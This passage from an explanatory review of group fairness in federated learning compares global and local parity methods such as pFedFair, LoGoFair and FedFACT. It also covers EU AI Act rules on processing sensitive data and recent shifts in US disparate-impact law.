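All these methods assume that clients know each person's group. PUFFLE can handle a client with no men, but not one that has never recorded sex. Such a client could still train on the prediction loss and leave the fairness term to the other clients, but the measured gap would omit its data. If department B did not record applicants' sex, the college would see only department A's equal admission rates and report a gap of zero instead of 0.48.

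A client could also guess the attribute, for instance from names. If the groups are equally large and 27% of the guesses are wrong at random, the measured gap shrinks by the same factor as in the *FedPF* example. But real guesses are rarely wrong at random. If they are less accurate for poorer applicants, for example, the measured gap could be too large or too small, and no simple correction would fix it.

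Some clients have the data but need legal permission to use it. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* includes duties to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph allowed their providers to use such data for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act's general provisions now refer to a new Article 4a instead of Article 10(5).

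The extension matters for federations because a bank that uses a shared model provided by another organisation can now rely on the same legal basis to check that model for bias. The amendments are already in force, although the deadlines for many high-risk obligations have moved to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The permission is narrow. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit reuse, apply up-to-date security and privacy measures, control access and record its reasons. Two further conditions affect the design of a federation:

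- **No other party may receive or access the data.** Federated training fits this condition because each client keeps its own records. The article does not mention per-group statistics. A total over thousands of people is unlikely to identify anyone, but a count from a group of three might, which is a practical reason to use secure aggregation and noise.
- **The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.** A penalty needs the sensitive attribute throughout training. After deletion, the client can no longer measure the gap for the same people if the model changes.

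Sex and age are not special categories, so a penalty on the gap between women and men does not need Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. The extended permission also does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A federation may therefore include banks that could lawfully use customers' ethnicity but have never recorded it, and the global gap would describe only the customers of banks that have recorded it.

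## Parity over the whole population or at each client

FedGFT, function tracking and the other global methods try to reduce the parity gap over all the clients' data. Whether that is the right goal depends on who makes the decisions and who is responsible for them. In Rychener, Kuhn and Hu's examples, banks that train a lending model together may want no gender gap across all their borrowers, while employers that share a hiring model must each treat their own applicants equally.

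### When each aim fits

Global parity fits when the concern is how a group fares overall, as in the admissions example. In that example, the disparity appears only in the global gap, and the clients have to work together to close it.

Local parity fits when each client makes its own decisions. If one employer unfairly rejects a woman, she gains nothing from another employer in the federation hiring more women than men, even though that would reduce the global gap.

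Client size also matters, because a small client cannot measure its own gap well. With 50 women and 50 men and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too large to check a five-point limit. The global gap measured across 100 such clients has a standard error of only one point.

Some organisations have reason to want both kinds of parity. A hospital network serves a whole city, but each patient goes to one hospital. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* uses this example and describes fairness to everyone the network serves as a legal requirement, but the source it cites is a 2022 bill in the US House of Representatives, not a law.

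### The case against one shared fair model

Haoyu Lei and Farzan Farnia found that parity pulls every group toward the majority's rate, and *pFedFair*, which they wrote with two colleagues, uses that finding to argue for local models. The paper assumes that each client must satisfy parity on its own data, and that one rule, based on a person's features and group, determines the true outcome at every client. The same classifier would be best for every client if there were no fairness requirement, but under the requirement, a client's best classifier selects applicants from every group at the base rate of that client's largest group. Clients with different majorities therefore need different classifiers.

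They also put a lower bound on what a single shared model costs. Let mₖ be the majority group's share at client k and dₖ the difference between the two groups' base rates there. Compared with the best fair model for each client, the shared model's extra error, added up over the clients, is at least

Σₖ (2mₖ − 1) · dₖ

where the sum includes only clients whose majority differs from the federation's. The formula as printed always gives zero, because it adds up differences that cancel, but the proof supports this version. The proof also assumes that the shared model approves the same share of people at every client.

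This example uses the earlier base rates of 30% for group 0 and 50% for group 1, a perfect predictor, and five clients of equal size. Group 0 makes up 80% of client 1 and 20% of each of the others, so it is 32% of the whole population.

| Rule | Approved at client 1 | Approved at clients 2–5 | Error at client 1 | Error at clients 2–5 | Total error | Global gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
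| One shared rate | 50% | 50% | 16% | 4% | 6.4% | 0 |
| Best local rates | 30% | 50% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 8.8 |

The shared rate raises client 1's error by 12 points, matching the formula: (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.20 = 0.12. The local rates, however, leave a global gap of 8.8 points, because half of group 0 applies to the client that approves only 30% of people, while 6% of group 1 does.

The proposition therefore doesn't refute a purely global aim. In this example, any models that close the global gap, shared or separate, have a total error of at least 6.4%, which the shared model achieves. This is because, whenever the chance of a favourable outcome depends on a person's features and group but not on the client, the most accurate way to reach global parity is to use one threshold per group, the same at every client. Separate models are more accurate in the table only because they are trained for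 a different aim.

They can also exclude applicants who would repay. At client 1, the best local rule rejects two in five such applicants from group 1, although the other clients would approve them.

### How pFedFair trains local models

pFedFair keeps a shared model w for accuracy and gives each client a personal model wₖ for fairness. Its objective is the plain average over clients of

Lₖ(w) + λ · [ fair loss of wₖ ] + (λγ/2) · ‖wₖ − w‖²

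The fair loss is the client's prediction loss plus a penalty on its local parity gap. The last term grows with the distance between the personal and shared models, so a client with little data still benefits from everyone else's. In this formula λ balances the shared and personal models, and a separate coefficient sets the strength of the fairness penalty. In each round, every client

1. computes the gradient of its ordinary loss for the shared model,
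2. fits its personal model, starting from the shared one,
3. computes the gradient of the fair loss for the personal model, and
4. updates its copy of the shared model with both gradients and sends it to the server, which averages the copies.

The clients do not need to report per-group statistics, because no one calculates a global gap.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on Adult and COMPAS with five clients each. On Adult, client 1 had 2,000 men and 400 women, and the other clients had the reverse. On COMPAS, client 1 was mostly white and the others mostly non-white. The table gives accuracy (per cent), then local disparity (percentage points), which by their definition is again twice the parity gap. The figures for clients 2–5 are averages.

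| Training | Adult, client 1 | Adult, clients 2–5 | COMPAS, client 1 | COMPAS, clients 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.1 / 18.8 | 87.2 / 26.6 | 65.8 / 29.1 | 67.7 / 29.6 |
| Each client alone, with penalty | 81.9 / 3.7 | 85.4 / 3.0 | 63.0 / 4.5 | 65.0 / 8.2 |
| Local fair training inside FedAvg | 81.9 / 10.4 | 86.3 / 6.4 | 63.8 / 15.5 | 65.9 / 12.9 |
| pFedFair | 84.7 / 3.1 | 86.7 / 2.3 | 65.4 / 5.1 | 67.0 / 6.3 |

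pFedFair was within a point of FedAvg's accuracy and removed most of the disparity. Its advantage over training alone was larger when each client had less data. With 20 clients on Adult, the clients with the unusual mix reached 82.5% accuracy with pFedFair and 75.2% alone.

The COMPAS disparities are less reliable. The test set had 600 people, or about 120 per client, and fewer than 20 of each client's people were from the smaller group. A parity gap measured on so few people has a standard error of about 13 points, much larger than the differences between the three fair methods.

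The other two datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, were photographs of faces divided among ten clients, two of which had the opposite gender mix to the rest. In Lei and colleagues' curves for the worst-off client, pFedFair had the best trade-off between error and disparity on both datasets.

None of these experiments measured the global gap or included a global penalty such as FedGFT's. They support pFedFair as a way to reach local parity but don't show how well it would achieve global parity.

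### Limits at both levels

Three methods let a federation set separate limits on the global gap and each client's gap. All three can start from a model the clients have already trained with FedAvg.

*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness* (March 2025) maximises accuracy subject to limits on the parity gaps. Accuracy and the gaps are both weighted sums of the model's rates of correct predictions for each true outcome, group and client, so the problem is a linear programme. Each client reports, once, how many people it has in each combination of group and outcome and how many of them the model classifies correctly. The server solves the programme for the best rates, and each client adjusts its decisions to match them.

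The adjustment is random. Suppose a client's model approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and the server sets a target of 40% for each. The client could follow the model for a randomly chosen 80% of the men and reject the other 20% whatever their scores. It could follow the model for a randomly chosen six in seven women and approve the rest.

Changing decisions at random can reverse ones the model was sure about, so it usually reduces accuracy more than moving a threshold does. The programme considers only random changes of this kind, so it can overstate the minimum loss of accuracy that fairness requires.

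*LoGoFair* moves the thresholds instead. It looks for the classifier with the lowest error among those within both limits. For demographic parity with two groups, its formula is equivalent to a separate threshold for group a at client k:

½ ± λ / (2sₐ) ± μₖ / (2sₐₖ)

Here sₐ is group a's share of all the data, and sₐₖ is the share of all the data that belongs to group a at client k. The signs are opposite for the two groups. λ enforces the global limit and is the same for every client, while μₖ enforces client k's own limit. The server combines the clients' updates to λ, and each client finds its μₖ privately.

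Suppose women are 40% of all records and λ = 0.04 in their favour. Their threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.45 everywhere, and the men's rises to about 0.53. At one bank, whose women and men each make up 10% of all records, the model already approves women more often. If that bank sets μₖ = 0.01 in favour of men, the women's threshold there returns to 0.50 and the men's falls to about 0.48.

The next table shows the effect of each limit on Adult. Each cell gives accuracy (per cent), the global gap and the local gap (both in percentage points). All the limits were one point. The linear programme was tested with two clients, people with a PhD and people without, and its local gap is the average of the two clients' gaps. LoGoFair was tested with five simulated clients that had very different shares of men and women, and its local gap is the largest at any client.

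| Limit | Linear programme | LoGoFair |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 84.5 / 22.6 / 28.7 | 83.8 / 17.6 / 19.2 |
| Global only | 81.0 / 0.3 / 15.5 | 82.2 / 1.8 / 8.9 |
| Local only | 81.0 / 2.3 / 4.4 | 82.5 / 4.7 / 3.7 |
| Both | 81.0 / 0.3 / 3.9 | 82.1 / 2.0 / 4.9 |

With only a global limit, a small client can keep a large gap. About 1% of the people in Adult have a PhD, so they hardly affect the global gap. An average local gap of 15.5 points therefore means that the gap among PhD holders was still about 30 points. Fixing it caused no measurable loss of accuracy, again because the group is so small.

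A global limit can even widen local gaps. Another test of the linear programme involved predicting public health insurance coverage in the 50 US states, this time with limits on equal opportunity. The global limit alone raised the average gap within states from 10.3 to 16.3 points.

They measured the effect of heterogeneity using images of skin conditions, with equalized odds as the fairness measure. Here, equalized odds compares how often the model is right about each group for every diagnosis. With a local limit of five points already in place, they tightened the global limit from 30 points to five. Accuracy did not fall when all five clients had the same share of women. When the shares ranged from 10% to 90%, it fell by 2.5% of its initial value.

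*FedFACT* (June 2025), from the same research group as LoGoFair, extends the approach to more than two outcomes and more than two groups. One version adjusts a trained model's decisions, much as LoGoFair does. In the other, each client weights its prediction errors by group and outcome during training, as in FedFB, but the weights depend on both a shared multiplier for the global limit and a private multiplier for the local limit. Each client's final classifier combines the shared model with a local model.

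The designers compared both versions with the linear programme on four datasets, including ENEM, which contains results from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table gives accuracy, the global gap and the largest local gap with both limits set to one point.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Linear programme | FedFACT, during training | FedFACT, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.5 / 17.7 / 23.1 | 81.1 / 2.6 / 5.9 | 82.0 / 0.1 / 4.0 | 82.7 / 1.3 / 2.7 |
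| COMPAS | 69.7 / 27.7 / 35.9 | 64.5 / 5.9 / 9.4 | 61.2 / 4.1 / 7.3 | 67.3 / 1.4 / 6.4 |
| CelebA | 89.1 / 14.4 / 13.1 | 85.6 / 3.1 / 5.8 | 86.2 / 3.8 / 4.7 | 87.1 / 0.9 / 1.7 |
| ENEM | 72.5 / 21.6 / 21.9 | 69.0 / 4.7 / 6.9 | 68.3 / 4.9 / 4.9 | 71.2 / 0.6 / 2.0 |

Adjusting decisions after training beat the linear programme on every measure, which suggests that the programme does overstate how much enforcing fairness reduces accuracy. It was also more accurate than FedFACT's training version on all four datasets. But the two versions differ in more than timing, because only the one applied after training uses each person's group when it makes a decision.

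The local gaps exceeded the one-point limit in every case. The clients set their thresholds on one sample of people and the researchers tested those thresholds on another, so small clients miss the target by chance.

These simulations also make both limits easier to satisfy than usual. The researchers gave each client a different share of each group but drew each group's members at random from one dataset. A shared model therefore approves about the same share of women at every client, and about the same share of men. This makes every local gap about equal to the global gap, so closing the global gap also closes the local ones, and vice versa.

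In a second test, FedFACT also varied the relationship between group and outcome from client to client. The version applied after training then lost 4.0 points of accuracy on Adult, up from 1.8, and 4.7 points on COMPAS, up from 2.4. The loss hardly changed on CelebA and ENEM.

### Whose disparity the law examines

In the United States, the legal idea closest to a parity gap is disparate impact. A rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than another without good reason. In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a plaintiff has had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity, so a gap alone is not enough. The employer could then defend the policy by showing that it served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed (Knappenberger, 2026,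 *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine since 2025:

- **April 2025.** An executive order told agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped investigating cases based only on disparate impact from 30 September, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.
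- **Late 2025 and early 2026.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and 21 state attorneys general objected (Orrick (2025) summarises their letter). The housing department proposed to rescind its own standard, which also drew objections from attorneys general, described in Orrick's *State attorneys general oppose HUD proposal to rescind discriminatory effects standard* (2026).
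- **June 2026.** The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It wants plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and to identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well.
- **August 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, a step covered by Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* and by Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
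- **October 2026.** The EEOC's proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines was under White House review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Several states have moved the other way. According to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' association, Illinois and New Jersey preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability in lending, New York reminded lenders that its own law still applies, and a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New Jersey's rules cover automated hiring tools and lending standards. A practice with a legitimate purpose can still break them if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same goal, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*.

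On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general jointly issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, so states and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The guidance, which creates no new obligations, covers lending, employment, housing, education and healthcare, as the fair-housing organisation NFHA (2026) noted.

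The guidance makes public and private entities responsible for the fairness of their own policies and practices. It does not discuss shared models, but it fairly clearly implies that each client in a federation is responsible for its own decisions. Suppose one lender favours men and another favours women, so that the global gap is zero. A woman rejected by the first lender would still complain about that lender's practice, and the second lender's record would probably be no defence.

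Separate clients in a federated system may not be separate legal entities. In the admissions example, the two clients are departments of one college. A court might consider the whole college, where the gap is 48 points, or each department's policy, which treats women and men equally. If the clients were two separate colleges, neither would have a disparity of its own, and no single defendant would be responsible for the combined gap between women and men.

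A federation's figures could still matter in court, because the accuracy–gap curve from a sweep over λ shows which alternative models were available and how accurate they were. A lender could use the curve to show that every fairer model was much less accurate, or a plaintiff could use it to show that a fairer model was almost as accurate.

Closing the gap also carries a legal risk. The attorneys general describe deliberately treating groups differently as the other basic form of discrimination, and LoGoFair does this by setting separate thresholds for women and men. The Justice Department similarly objected that the EEOC guidelines pressured employers to make decisions based on race. An institution that wants a smaller gap may therefore prefer methods that use the sensitive attribute only during training, such as FedGFT or the training version of FedFACT, even if they are less accurate.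 These methods may also be unlawful, because their training still aims at equal rates between groups.

### Simulated clients and real institutions

The choice between the two aims depends on how real institutions differ, which most experiments cannot show. Taik and colleagues searched a computer science database for papers on fairness and bias in federated learning published up to December 2024, and classified 121 of them by motive, definition, method and test data. Papers on group fairness often cited finance, justice and healthcare as motives but mostly tested on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. Only one of them started from a real federated problem and tested on data from it.

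Simulated clients usually differ only in their data, but real clients also differ in resources, legal duties and goals, which affect whether they take part. For example, a server that drops slow clients from a round may leave out the records of the people those clients serve, and a penalty calculated from the remaining clients cannot correct for this.

Most of the group-fairness methods in the review act on local training and on the way the server combines the models. Taik and colleagues argue that harm also arises before and after those stages. They distinguish three kinds:

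- **Quality of service.** The model works worse for some clients or groups.
- **Allocation.** Some people do not get their fair share of loans, care or other resources.
- **Representation.** The system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped views of a group.

In lending, a parity gap measures only decisions about people who applied. It does not detect whether a lender's advertising failed to reach a group, or whether the lender charges that group's approved applicants higher interest rates. It also counts every approval as a benefit, although a borrower who cannot repay may be worse off with the loan.

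Taik and colleagues also point out that fairness goals can conflict. In a fraud-detection model that several banks share, focusing on overall performance may mostly benefit the largest banks, while local group fairness may reduce overall accuracy. Paying banks according to their contribution can penalise a bank that serves a minority, because its data look unusual. They recommend asking who could be harmed at each stage before choosing a fairness definition.

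Later work has used more realistic data, though some of the clients are still simulated. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a medical-imaging dataset for research on group fairness. Its larger set of patients consists of 16,681 people from one eye hospital, whom the researchers divided into three simulated sites. The chest X-ray part uses real institutional boundaries, taking 10,000 images from each of two existing collections and treating each collection as a client. The two collections differ in their patients' race, age and sex.

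Even there, the researchers chose the images so that 40.5% showed disease at each site. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but it removes a real difference between institutions. Differences in outcome rates are one reason a shared model can satisfy global parity and still leave local gaps.

FairLoRA adapts a pretrained image model and gives each demographic group a few parameters of its own. On the eye data, it recognised glaucoma better than the other methods but did not have the smallest parity gap. At two of the three simulated sites, the difference between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions was 18.0 and 27.4 points with FairLoRA, compared with 4.2 and 16.4 with PromptFL, which does not account for fairness. The overall AUROC was 80.2% and 78.7% with FairLoRA, and 72.6% and 74.7% with PromptFL.

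Li and colleagues judge fairness mainly by whether the model is about equally accurate for every group, and they consider the parity measure less informative when there are more than two groups. In diagnosis, another reason to prefer accuracy is that disease rates can differ between groups, and parity would then mean missed cases or false alarms.
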